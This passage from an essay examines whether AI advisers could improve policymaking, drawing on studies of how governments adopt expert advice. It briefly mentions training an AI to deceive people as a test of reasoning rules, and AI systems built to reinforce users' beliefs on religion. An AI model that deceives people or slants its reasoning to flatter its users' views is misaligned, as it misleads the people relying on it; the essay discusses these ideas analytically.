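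Mathematics suits this method very well, since computers can check proofs. Short-term forecasting suits it fairly well, because hundreds of outcomes can arrive within months. But small differences in skill still take a long time to detect. The professionals' lead of 1.25 points in spring 2026 came from 99 questions and had a margin of error of plus or minus 3.62 points. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so confirming a lead that small would take about 830 questions. A finance ministry that passed five major bills a year would need more than 160 years to reach that number. A lead of 20 points, like the professionals' lead in 2025, could be detected after about 20 questions, but the ministry would still need four years, and companies replace their AI models much faster than that.

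It is also unclear how anyone would score the forecasts. Suppose an adviser predicts that a bill will cut unemployment from 7 percent to 6 percent. Parliament passes it, and unemployment turns out to be 6.5 percent. The adviser was exactly right about the bill's effect if unemployment would otherwise have been 7.5 percent, but the bill did nothing if it would have been 6.5 percent anyway. Nobody can observe which is true, because parliament can't both pass and reject the bill. For the same reason, an adviser whose advice governments ignored couldn't prove that they should have listened. Governments can sometimes get around this by trying a policy in some towns and not in others, but they can't do that with a trade agreement or a war.

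There is some evidence that AI systems are weaker on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these questions about a year ago, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

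Good conditional forecasts wouldn't be enough either. Parliaments may be more likely to pass a tax break for older workers when employers are short of staff, and at such times more older people work anyway. A system could correctly forecast high employment if the tax break passed, even if the tax break had no effect. One remedy is to forecast many combinations of circumstances separately, then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. To find out whether AI can forecast the effects of decisions, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Unlike with a real country, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

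The same lack of feedback makes systems harder to train. Shulman notes that a developer can test a system on the careers of a million workers, each partly independent of the others, but that "we have only one history" of the world economy. Once a system has learned that there was a recession in 2008, it has also learned a good deal about unemployment and health in the following years, so questions about those are no longer fair tests.

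AI systems are also weaker at open-ended work that calls for judgement than at tasks whose results a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new evidence of this gap in November 2026. It had previously found that the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling every four months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article links the gap to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts and works best when a computer can recognise success.

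Policy offers few of the checks that help a company improve an AI system, and much the same checks would help an outsider trust it. This is a serious problem for Shulman's argument, because advice that is hard to verify is also likely to be less accurate.

Shulman's answer is to find rules of good reasoning that demonstrably work on questions with known answers, and then apply them to harder ones. One rule might be to consider whether you would judge the evidence differently if it favoured the other party. Developers could test the rules by training an AI system to deceive people while still following the rules. They could also give a system only the information available in 1900 and see whether it foresaw quantum mechanics. This research seems promising, but it works only if skill on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't. The results on conditional questions suggest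 that this isn't automatic.

### What leaders would use the advice for

Leaders can act on advice without proving to anyone else that it is good. Shulman expects presidents and party chiefs to have systems that their own allies have built or audited, and to use them in private. He also thinks that AI would make up for the shortage of trusted experts who can carry out decisions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than AI's abilities do. An AI adviser might tell a president which commission was delaying a vaccine trial, but the president would still need the legal power to overrule it.

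Wiblin also objects that politics is about power as well as understanding. In 2020, for example, the Democrats could have asked their own advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman replies that much of the public, and many of a party's own activists, would find this horrible. He adds that such tactics succeed mainly when voters blame the wrong people, though he admits they often do.

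The objection shows that Shulman's argument involves two kinds of adviser. A private adviser answers its owner's questions. If a president asks how to get re-elected, the advice will be good for the country only to the extent that voters reward good government. The claims about blame and voters require a public adviser like HonestGPT, whose estimates everyone can see. Leaders want results, so they will very likely listen to AI, but that doesn't make them likely to submit to a public adviser that might contradict them.

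Shulman also worries that people will choose AI systems that favor their existing beliefs. Few would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them, but many already prefer news that confirms what they think. A believer might notice that honest AI tends to weaken people's faith and ask for a system that helps them stay faithful. That system would reason normally about plumbing and computer code but differently about religion. Governments could do the same on a larger scale. Shulman imagines Iran's ruling clerics choosing AI that strengthens belief, using it themselves, and becoming steadily more extreme as they competed to seem loyal. His best guess is still that AI will bring people much closer to agreement on the facts.

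People can also reject a forecast without choosing a different system. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause on which his own movement was spending heavily. Their estimates were 1 percent and 2.2 percent. He decided that such systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that this looked bad for someone who expected others to be too stubborn to listen. He may well have been right, since AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. But politicians could give the same reason for rejecting almost any unwelcome forecast, because the biggest political questions are nearly always unusual.

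### Blame and votes

Suppose HonestGPT gives a new vaccine a 70 percent chance of working. The order costs €1 billion, and a working vaccine would be worth €10 billion. Buying it is clearly sensible, since the expected gain is €6 billion, but there is a 30 percent chance that the minister will have spent €1 billion on nothing. A minister who expects to be attacked for a failure and to get little credit for a success may well refuse. A public estimate changes these incentives, because the minister can cite it to defend a purchase that fails, and the opposition can cite it to criticise a refusal to buy.

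This protection depends on the adviser's reputation, which can differ from its accuracy. A minister who cites a system that half the country distrusts has to defend the source as well as the decision. But if nearly everyone respects the system, officials can follow it without fear of blame, even on questions where it has no record. The fear of blame could therefore make AI advice hard to ignore whether or not it was any good. Boswell saw the same motive in British ministers' reliance on scientists during the pandemic.

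Shulman says that the political effect could be enormous even if only 5 percent of voters took the advice seriously and voted accordingly. The arithmetic supports this in a close two-party race. If a government leads by 52 to 48 and 5 of every 100 voters switch from it to the opposition, it loses by 47 to 53. The margin moves by 10 points because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

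That is the most favourable case, in which all five had planned to vote for the government. If they had been evenly divided between the parties, only 2.5 could switch, and the government would lose by 49.5 to 50.5. The margin would also move by only 5 points if all five were government supporters who stayed at home instead of switching. Close elections are decided by less than that, so the effect would still matter. But these voters would have to care more about the rejected advice than about everything else the parties disagreed on.

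Shulman suggests that voters could ask an AI adviser which party would leave them better off in four years. The single answer would cover every issue, but it would be a conditional forecast of the most difficult kind. Voters could never compare the two outcomes, since only one party would win.

Shulman concedes that most voters couldn't understand the system's code either, and that the public often fails to recognise even a very strong scientific consensus. He hopes that watchdogs and newspapers would check the system on the public's behalf, and that misreporting an honest AI's advice would eventually become as disreputable as inventing a source. Alexander thinks AI has some advantages with the public, since an "11 percent chance" sounds falsely precise from a person but natural from a machine. But he is pessimistic about the next few years, because governments already adopt policies that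 almost no expert supports, and clever people post claims online that they could have corrected by briefly consulting a chatbot. He thinks a long record of good judgments might gradually restore the trust that experts lost in the late 2010s and early 2020s.

Until then, voters who follow politics closely would be the most likely to hear that a leader had rejected an AI system's advice. By Shulman's own account, many of them follow politics because they enjoy cheering on their side, which makes them unlikely to switch.

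## What decides whether governments act on expert advice

Shulman's argument assumes that leaders who want results will act on good advice once they trust it. Researchers have tested a similar assumption with human advisers by checking what officials who had sound evidence about a cheap policy later did with it.

### Seventy-three trials in American cities

Between 2015 and 2019 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services, helped American cities improve their letters and emails to residents. One trial aimed to get more people to pay overdue traffic fines. People who owed money received either the usual letter or a simpler one, chosen at random, and the trial measured how many in each group paid within three months.

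*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 of these trials in 30 cities. Over a year starting in March 2021, the researchers contacted each department involved about four times to find out what it had sent since the trial. The cities had adopted a tested change in 20 cases, or 27 percent.

This figure is low given that the trials had already cleared most of the usual obstacles. The changes were cheap, and the staff who would have to adopt them had helped to design them. Legal and political objections had come up before each trial began, and the evidence came from each city's own residents. The changes also had a modest effect. On average, they raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15 percent to 17 percent.

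The researchers also asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar units, to predict the results. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) report some of these forecasts in a brief with the same title.

| Trials | Average forecast of adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| All 73 | 32% | 27% |
| Smallest third of effects | 13% | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 49% | 38% |
| City had not sent such a letter or email before | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
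| City already sent one | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

Cities adopted only 30 percent of the changes with a statistically significant benefit, compared with 25 percent of those that had no effect or did harm, although the experts had expected the strength of the evidence to matter most. Adoption was 21 points higher for changes with large effects, but with only about 24 trials in each third by effect size, that difference has a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. The study therefore can't rule out that strong evidence helps a good deal. It does show that whether the communication was old or new mattered more, since the gap in adoption between the two was 55 points.

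Good results rarely persuaded a city to keep sending a letter it had not sent before. Cities even dropped two new communications that had raised the response by more than 20 points. Evidence seems to have been more useful for choosing between versions of a letter. In five of the six trials where a city tested several new versions and went on to use one, it picked the version that had worked best.

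DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the gap is organisational inertia. When a city already sends a letter, somebody has the job of sending it, and adopting the change means pasting in new text. A new letter needs a person to send it, a list of addresses and a date in the calendar, and once the trial was over nobody had the job of arranging these. The cities that failed to adopt new letters sent no letter at all. Postage can't be the main cause, because the gap was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. The gap also appears between trials in the same city, so the main cause can't be that well-run cities both send more letters and adopt more changes.

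If the cities had adopted every change that worked, the outcomes they cared about would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but they improved by only 0.9. City staff told the researchers that priority from their leaders would help them most, ahead of money, logistical help, extra staff and training. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful.

### Mayors who hear about a proven policy

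The American cities already had the evidence, but many governments have never heard of the research that could help them. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities to study what happens when governments learn about such research. At a convention in 2016, they invited 881 randomly selected mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained the research findings and gave the mayors a printed summary. Another 937 mayors at the convention received no invitation.

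About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending reminder letters. Of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 percent were sending them. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent the letters by 10 percentage points.

For every 100 mayors who attended, roughly 32 would have sent the letters anyway, 10 adopted them because of the session, and 58 still didn't send them. Since most invited mayors stayed away, the invitations produced only about four extra adoptions per 100 mayors invited. That is still an excellent result for a 45-minute session, and it shows that some mayors had lacked only the information. For most of the others, lack of information was either not the obstacle or not the only one. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian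 data, the session seemed to have more effect where the municipality already sent taxpayers some kind of letter. They see this as a sign of the same inertia as in the United States, but warn that other explanations also fit.

The effect of the evidence is also hard to separate from the effect of the people who presented it. The mayors heard about the letters from an organisation they trusted and from researchers at well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation from the same people, with no studies behind it, might have worked just as well. If so, the mayors were responding to who gave the advice, and the session had political authority as well as good evidence.

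In a second experiment, with 764 officials from 579 municipalities, Hjort and colleagues tested whether officials want research and believe it. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and could then buy the result of a real study with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. The average official gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials gave up more tickets for large studies than for small ones, and revised their guesses more after reading the large ones. About a quarter didn't revise their guesses at all.

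### How officials weigh a new study

Officials who change their minds can still change them by the wrong amount. Suppose an official expects free school meals to raise attendance by 6 points, and a new study finds a rise of 2. If the official's guess and the study are equally precise, the best new estimate is 4, halfway between them. If the study's margin of error is twice as wide as the official's, the study should get only a fifth of the weight, because weight is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. The estimate should fall only to 5.2.

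*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested whether people reason like this, through experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops for government officials, aid staff and researchers. Participants spread bets across the possible effects of a programme, then did so again after seeing some results. The experimenters varied the size of the effect and the margin of error.

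Participants paid too little attention to the margin of error, so they treated imprecise and precise studies too much alike. They also changed their estimates more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse by the same amount. Together, these two errors could make someone expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than the evidence justified. Participants also became too certain, and their range of likely effects was 31 percent too narrow. Officials started out more optimistic and more confident than the researchers despite knowing less about the programmes, but both groups made much the same errors when they read new results.

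Only 162 of the 526 people eligible at the workshops finished the survey, and all of them had come to an event about evaluating policy, so other officials may do worse. The preference for good news is also uncertain. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of it in Brazil, although their test was not very precise.

If officials do give favourable results extra weight, more evidence won't correct the bias. An official who reads ten mixed studies of one programme, and gives the good ones extra weight, will end up favouring it over a better programme with only one study. An AI adviser that can find ten studies in a minute could make this worse. It could also help by combining the studies into a single estimate before the official reads any of them, and by saying how many people they covered. Vivalt and Coville found that people weighed results more sensibly when they saw the sample size instead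 of the equivalent margin of error.

### A duty to respond

City staff wanted their leaders to make adoption a priority. A law can force leaders to give advice some attention by requiring them to respond to it publicly, a duty often called "comply or explain".

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 created an independent Climate Change Committee and required the government to set legal limits on greenhouse gas emissions, called carbon budgets, for each five-year period. The committee recommends the level of each budget. Ministers can choose a different level but must then publish their reasons. The committee also reports to parliament every year on the country's progress, and the government must reply by 15 October.

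Britain's fourth carbon budget shows how law can help expert advice survive opposition. In December 2010 the Committee on Climate Change recommended limiting greenhouse gas emissions to 1,950 million tonnes for 2023 to 2027, about half the 1990 level. The business secretary, Vince Cable, opposed it in a letter to colleagues. The cabinet adopted the committee's figure, but the sceptics won a promise to review it in 2014. The Climate Change Act allows ministers to change a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly since they set it, and the review left the limit unchanged.

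Advisers can keep an unwelcome recommendation under consideration after ministers postpone it. In 2012 the UK's Climate Change Committee advised the government to count international flights and shipping in carbon budgets. The government postponed the decision, but the committee kept raising it in later advice. In 2021 ministers included both in the sixth budget, which covers 2033 to 2037.

The committee has had much less success with the policies that would meet these targets. In 2024 it judged that credible plans covered only a third of the emissions cuts needed for the country's 2030 target. This is because a limit for a period twelve years away causes today's ministers little political trouble, while a rule about boilers or farming annoys people before the next election. A minister can satisfy the duty to respond by explaining why a policy must wait. The committee's success with targets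 may also slightly overstate its influence, because advisers who want to remain influential have some reason to recommend what a government can be persuaded to accept.

The duty lasts only as long as parliament wants it. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act.

### A legal place in the procedure

A ministry can respond to advice and still ignore it, but an estimate is harder to ignore when the number of votes a bill needs depends on it. The United States Congress gave budget estimates something like this role in 1974, when it created the Congressional Budget Office to estimate what bills would cost, known as scoring. For tax bills, the office must use estimates from another nonpartisan body, the Joint Committee on Taxation.

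Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, requires only a simple majority. But any senator can object to a provision that would increase deficits beyond the period the bill covers, usually ten years, and it takes 60 votes to overrule a valid objection. An estimate of a provision's effect on deficits can therefore determine whether a party can pass its bill alone.

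In 2017 the Republicans had 52 senators and wanted to cut taxes. Congress had allowed itself to add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, and the official estimate for the final bill was $1.46 trillion. Permanent cuts to both personal and corporate taxes would have raised deficits after the tenth year. The Republicans therefore made the corporate rate cut permanent and had most of the personal tax cuts expire at the end of 2025.

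The treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had said the cuts would pay for themselves through growth. Republicans who agreed with him thought the estimates were wrong but still wrote the law to fit them. In Weiss's terms this was instrumental use, and it didn't depend on anyone believing the advice. An AI system's estimates could have the same effect if a parliament wrote them into its rules, even if they were inaccurate.

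Politicians who can't ignore an official estimate may change the assumptions behind it. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 leaves the final say over estimates to the budget committees of Congress. When Republicans wanted to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent in 2025, Lindsey Graham, the chair of the Senate's committee, used a baseline that assumed the expiring cuts would continue, which made the estimated cost of extending them almost zero. The Congressional Budget Office, using the normal assumption that the cuts would end on schedule, estimated that the whole act would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The Senate passed it by 51 votes to 50.

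The dispute here was about what to compare the bill with, not about the office's arithmetic, and the rules left that choice to a politician. Other governments use budget estimates earlier in the process. In the Netherlands, an official bureau estimates what the parties' manifestos would cost before elections. Politicians also sometimes attack the estimators themselves.

### A model that opposed governments accepted

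Parliaments can give an adviser a formal role in their rules, but no parliament has authority over sovereign states, so advice in international negotiations needs the agreement of governments that want different things. The clearest success is probably a computer model called RAINS, which European governments used in the early 1990s to negotiate cuts in sulphur dioxide. This gas comes mostly from burning coal and oil and causes acid rain, and the wind often carries it across borders.

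In 1985, governments made a first agreement in which each promised to cut its emissions by 30 percent. They did this without an integrated model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*. Negotiators planned a uniform cut of 60 percent for the next agreement, but they eventually signed one with different targets for different countries. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) attributes this change mainly to the RAINS model. Hordijk and Amann both led work on the model, so they had an interest in its reputation, but they explain in some detail how the negotiators came to trust it.

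The first step was to have neutral people build the RAINS model. It came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, which had staff from many countries and funding from scientific organisations on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Hordijk and Amann think that a model by Swedish researchers alone would have aroused suspicion, because Sweden suffered badly from other countries' pollution, and that one by Russians would have too.

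Governments then supplied the data. The modellers went through the figures with each country separately and made them freely available. This must have made the results harder to dismiss, since a government that disliked its target would have had to dispute its own figures. Selin (2013) adds in *Case Study*, a set of MIT teaching slides, that the negotiators could compare RAINS with two other models, so they didn't have to rely on a single answer.

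Officials could also question the model themselves. After a few hours of training, someone with no technical background could ask what it would cost to protect the forest soils of Bohemia and usually get an answer within minutes. Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, lists three conditions for using a model to resolve a dispute: everyone must accept its use, everyone must understand it at some level, and everyone should feel that the process belongs to them. RAINS met all three fairly well.

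Most importantly, the negotiators kept control of the goal. Scientists had estimated a *critical load* for each type of ecosystem, which is the amount of acid it can take each year without lasting damage. Granite soils have low critical loads, and limestone soils, which neutralise acid, have high ones. The negotiators decided how much of Europe to protect and asked for the cheapest way to do it. In 1992 they requested a range of scenarios, and Selin gives the results for the main ones:

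| Plan | Cut in emissions since 1980 | Cost per year (billion Deutschmarks) | Area of ecosystems protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' existing plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Uniform 60 percent cut | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| 60 percent "gap closure" | 59% | 26 | 93% |
| Agreement signed in 1994 | 53% | 29 | 90% |
| Best available technology everywhere | 83% | 82 | 97% |

The "gap closure" plan would have closed 60 percent of the gap between the acid that each area received and its critical load. It would have cut total emissions by about as much as the uniform plan, but in places where cuts were cheap or did the most good. It would have cost 8 billion marks a year less and protected more of Europe.

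Even so, the negotiators took a long time to give up the uniform cut, which looked fair and was easy to defend at home. The model let them change position without embarrassment. *The computer as mediator*, which discusses four such negotiations, says that an independent model allows opponents to be "convinced" without "conceding" to one another. A minister could tell voters that the calculations had changed instead of saying that the Norwegians had won.

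The gap-closure plan became the basis of the agreement, but the version the governments signed cost 3 billion marks a year more and protected slightly less. The difference roughly measures the efficiency they gave up to get everyone to sign. The signed version still cost less and protected more than the uniform cut.

Sulphur emissions in Europe fell by more than 60 percent in twenty years, but changes in energy use account for part of that, so the fall is not a good measure of the model's effect. The change in the negotiators' plan is better evidence. They had wanted one target for every country but ended up with a different target for each, which they probably could not have agreed on without a shared way to calculate them.

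### When a government walks away

An earlier model also helped opponents reach an agreement, but that agreement fared worse. In the 1970s, governments negotiating a treaty on the law of the sea disagreed about mining metals from the deep ocean floor. According to LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, a study guide to a well-known book on negotiation, India wanted mining companies to pay a fee and the United States refused. The two sides compromised after examining an MIT model that simulated a mine's costs and profits. The leader of the MIT project gives a similar account in Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, and says the model helped bring consensus.

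*Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) analyses the negotiators' detailed agreement on payments and its rejection by the United States. Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, refused to sign the treaty in 1982 because it objected to the whole system for controlling seabed mining. The model could show what a mine could afford to pay, but not whether an international body should be in charge of the seabed, which was what the new administration cared about. *The computer as mediator* warns that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

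Governments are still arguing about the terms. MIT produced another economic model for them in 2019, which the International Seabed Authority (2022) was using to compare three ways of charging mining companies. In March 2026 the authority's members had still not agreed on rules for commercial mining, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports.

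### What a better or cheaper adviser would change

The American cities give some idea of what cheap AI advice would achieve. They paid nothing for expert help with designing and analysing their trials, and the advice concerned their own letters and came with evidence from their own residents. They adopted 27 percent of the changes, and an AI adviser could hardly have offered them much more. Free advice would probably make a bigger difference to governments like the Brazilian municipalities, which often have few experts to ask. But an AI adviser would help only if mayors asked the right question, and a mayor who has never thought about reminder letters may not ask about them.

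Faster advice would also help. In May 2017 the House of Representatives passed a health care bill about three weeks before the Congressional Budget Office published its estimate for the final version. A system that could produce a credible estimate overnight would have removed lack of time as an excuse for voting without one, though some members may have preferred to vote without one.

AI systems could reduce inertia in a way that human advisers can't, because they can do much of the work they recommend. A system that wrote the new letter, kept the address list up to date and prepared the mailing every spring would make a new letter almost as easy to send as an old one. It would also still have a record of the trial after the official who ran it had left. In the American study, cities adopted 33 percent of the changes when that official was still there and 19 percent when the official had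 left, although the difference could be due to chance.

But someone in charge still has to approve the mailing, and city staff thought they needed their leaders' attention more than practical help. Advice that is easy to produce could make that attention scarcer. A department head who used to receive one good proposal a year might now receive fifty, all with respectable evidence, and have no more time to read them.

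Better advice helps even less against vetoes. Reagan's administration and Graham both had the formal power to act as they did, and both already had forecasts. Where governments have opposed interests, an AI adviser could help by searching for deals that leave everyone better off, as RAINS did for sulphur.

RAINS could answer most questions in minutes, yet eleven years passed between the start of work on it in 1983 and the agreement in 1994. Much of that time went on checking data with suspicious governments and getting negotiators used to the idea of unequal cuts. AI could speed up the checking, but it would also let every delegation bring its own model. When models were still expensive, Samarasan had already seen that this could lead negotiators to spend as much effort attacking each other's models as looking for a settlement. People in the field called this "the battle of the printout".

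## Selective use of expert advice, and how experts come to be seen as partisan

Negotiators who attack each other's models have at least looked at the same evidence, but in domestic politics each side often cites research that the other never mentions. This selective use of advice needn't harm the adviser. An adviser becomes politicised when people come to see them, rightly or wrongly, as belonging to one political side. Either can happen without the other. A minister can quote an economist selectively for years while both parties continue to respect the economist, and a statistics office can lose the trust of half the country even if nobody misquotes its figures.

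### Which research each party cites

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang searched for references to scientific papers in 49,345 documents from US congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 US think tanks with a clear political leaning. A document from a committee under Democratic control was nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as one from a committee under Republican control. A document from a left-leaning think tank was more than five times as likely to do so as one from a right-leaning think tank. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited about 196 more papers in the next two-year Congress, so the gap isn't only due to differences between committees.

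The two sides also cite different papers. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) measured how many of about 191,000 cited papers were cited by both sides. They then estimated how many would be if party made no difference, by randomly shuffling the party labels while keeping each paper's number of citations the same.

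| Where the citations appeared | Papers cited by both sides | Expected if party made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Think tanks | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Both combined | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The combined figure of 6.7 percent overstates the partisan divide, because most papers get so few citations that the two sides would rarely cite the same one even if they chose at random. Party roughly halves the overlap expected by chance, and in Congress alone it reduces that overlap by less than a third.

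Two sides can each quote research accurately and still draw on different evidence. Furnas and colleagues compared two think-tank papers on the minimum wage, one from the left-leaning Urban Institute and one from the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. Of the 62 scientific papers they cited between them, only one appeared in both. The Urban Institute cited several studies of how a higher minimum wage affects different groups, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only studies of lost jobs and labour supply. Someone deciding whether to raise the minimum wage would need to know about both kinds of effect. People who weigh gains and losses differently will look up different effects, so a disagreement about values can lead them to rely on different facts.

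Papers that both sides cited had about 63 times the average number of scientific citations for their field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one side cited. The shared papers were also older when policy documents cited them, and more often peer reviewed. These differences remained when Furnas and Wang compared papers on nearly identical subjects. Shared papers were relatively common on taxation, health care costs and drug prices, and rare on environmental governance, race and gender.

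The study can't show that a paper's age or quality caused both sides to accept it. But if acceptance depends on years of scrutiny, the rapid replacement of AI models would make it harder for AI advisers to gain acceptance from both sides and to build a track record.

The true divide may also be wider than these figures suggest. The researchers assigned each committee to the party with the majority in its chamber, so a paper cited by a Democratic witness at a Republican-run hearing counts as a Republican citation. And two politicians can cite the same paper for opposite purposes.

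Political insiders in both parties may choose sources partly by reputation. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around American government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among the Democrats, 96 percent trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and 44 percent trusted them completely. Among the Republicans, the figures were 64 percent and 10 percent.

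### A famous figure about public debt

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which became one of the most influential papers in recent economics. They sorted the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 rich countries into four groups by the size of each country's public debt. They reported that, on average, economies grew by about 3 to 4 percent a year when debt was below 90 percent of annual national output and shrank by 0.1 percent a year when it was above 90 percent.

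Governments had just borrowed heavily to get through the financial crisis, and politicians who wanted to cut spending used this figure to support their case. Paul Ryan, the Republican chair of the House budget committee, called it "conclusive empirical evidence" in his 2013 budget plan, which cited no other research on how debt affects growth. Britain's Conservative chancellor, George Osborne, cited it too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists Kent Conrad, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's budget committee, among the politicians who used it. According to Carrier Management (2013), the European commissioner Olli Rehn referred to "serious academic research" behind the 90 percent threshold, and the G20 countries planned to discuss cutting their debts to well below it.

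That same month, three economists at the University of Massachusetts obtained the original spreadsheet. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), Herndon, Ash and Pollin put average growth above 90 percent at 2.2 percent a year instead of −0.1 percent. A formula that should have averaged 20 rows covered only 15, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out some early post-war years for three countries, and had given every country equal weight however many years it had spent above 90 percent. Herndon and colleagues calculated what each of these did to the result:

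| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| All the data, every year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Missing years and equal weight for each country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and a copying error | −0.1% |

The spreadsheet error that made the headlines moved the figure by only 0.3 points on its own. Much more of the difference came from New Zealand. Its debt was above 90 percent of GDP for five years, in which growth averaged 2.6 percent, but the missing data left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent. Because countries were weighted equally, that one year counted as much as Britain's 19. Only seven countries remained in the high-debt group, and the six besides New Zealand averaged growth of 1.2 percent.

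In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) acknowledged the spreadsheet error. In *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they called it "sobering" but denied that it affected their central message. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) defended the weighting as a normal way to stop one country's peculiarities from dominating an average. This is reasonable, since 19 consecutive years in one country aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence. But the weighting works badly when a country contributes only one year and that year was disastrous.

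Even in the corrected figures, growth was about one percentage point lower in the group with debt above 90 percent of GDP than in the group just below. The correction removed the sudden collapse in growth, which politicians had found the most useful part. It also left open whether debt slows growth or slow growth creates debt, since recessions reduce tax revenue and push up spending.

The politicians had left out much of the information available in 2010. The original paper also gave medians, which showed growth only about one percentage point lower above the threshold. In August that year Reinhart and Rogoff explained that 90 percent wasn't a sharp cutoff. They compared it to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, since a crash doesn't go from unlikely at 54 to nearly certain at 56. *The Reinhart and Rogoff magical 90 percent threshold loses its magic?*, written for the Economic Policy Institute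 by one of the researchers involved, describes another 2010 study that found very little evidence of a threshold in American history. The institute leans left, so Ryan had little reason to quote it. Reinhart and Rogoff share some of the blame, because their first paper made the threshold sound like a breaking point.

The correction seems to have changed few policies. Two months later Osborne announced another £11.5 billion in spending cuts. He had other arguments for them, but a government that gives up evidence but keeps the policy was probably using that evidence to substantiate a position, in Boswell's sense.

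Reinhart and Rogoff were not at first seen as partisan, although politicians used their work selectively. Rogoff points out that Bill Clinton, campaigning for Barack Obama in 2012, cited their book on financial crises to explain why the recovery was slow. Democrats and Republicans were quoting different works by the two economists. By late 2013, however, Rogoff was publicly denying that politics had motivated their research. Politicians' use of the debt figure had led people to associate the economists with austerity, although the pair also recommended writing off some countries' debts.

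A politician who wants to cite a helpful study depends on somebody having written one. AI advisers remove this dependence by allowing selective querying, which means asking several systems, or one system in several wordings, and publishing only the answer one wanted. If each try independently had a one in five chance of producing the desired answer, ten tries would produce it at least once 89 percent of the time.

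### When advisers take a side

Advisers sometimes politicise themselves. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on more than 4,000 Americans the following summer. Zhang randomly assigned them to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design.

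Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. When Zhang offered them articles from the journal on how well vaccines worked, they were more than a third less likely to ask for one. Their trust in scientists in general also fell, though by less. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and neither group changed its view of the candidates much.

The experiment measured reactions within minutes, and most Americans never read *Nature*, so the real endorsement probably did less damage than these results suggest. The experiment also took place after the election, when few people had much reason to reconsider either candidate. *Nature* defended its decision in 2023, arguing that it should speak out when a candidate threatens science itself. That may be a good reason for a journal, which nobody has to consult, but an official adviser needs people on both sides to listen.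 Endorsing a candidate would lose the adviser that audience and change very few votes.

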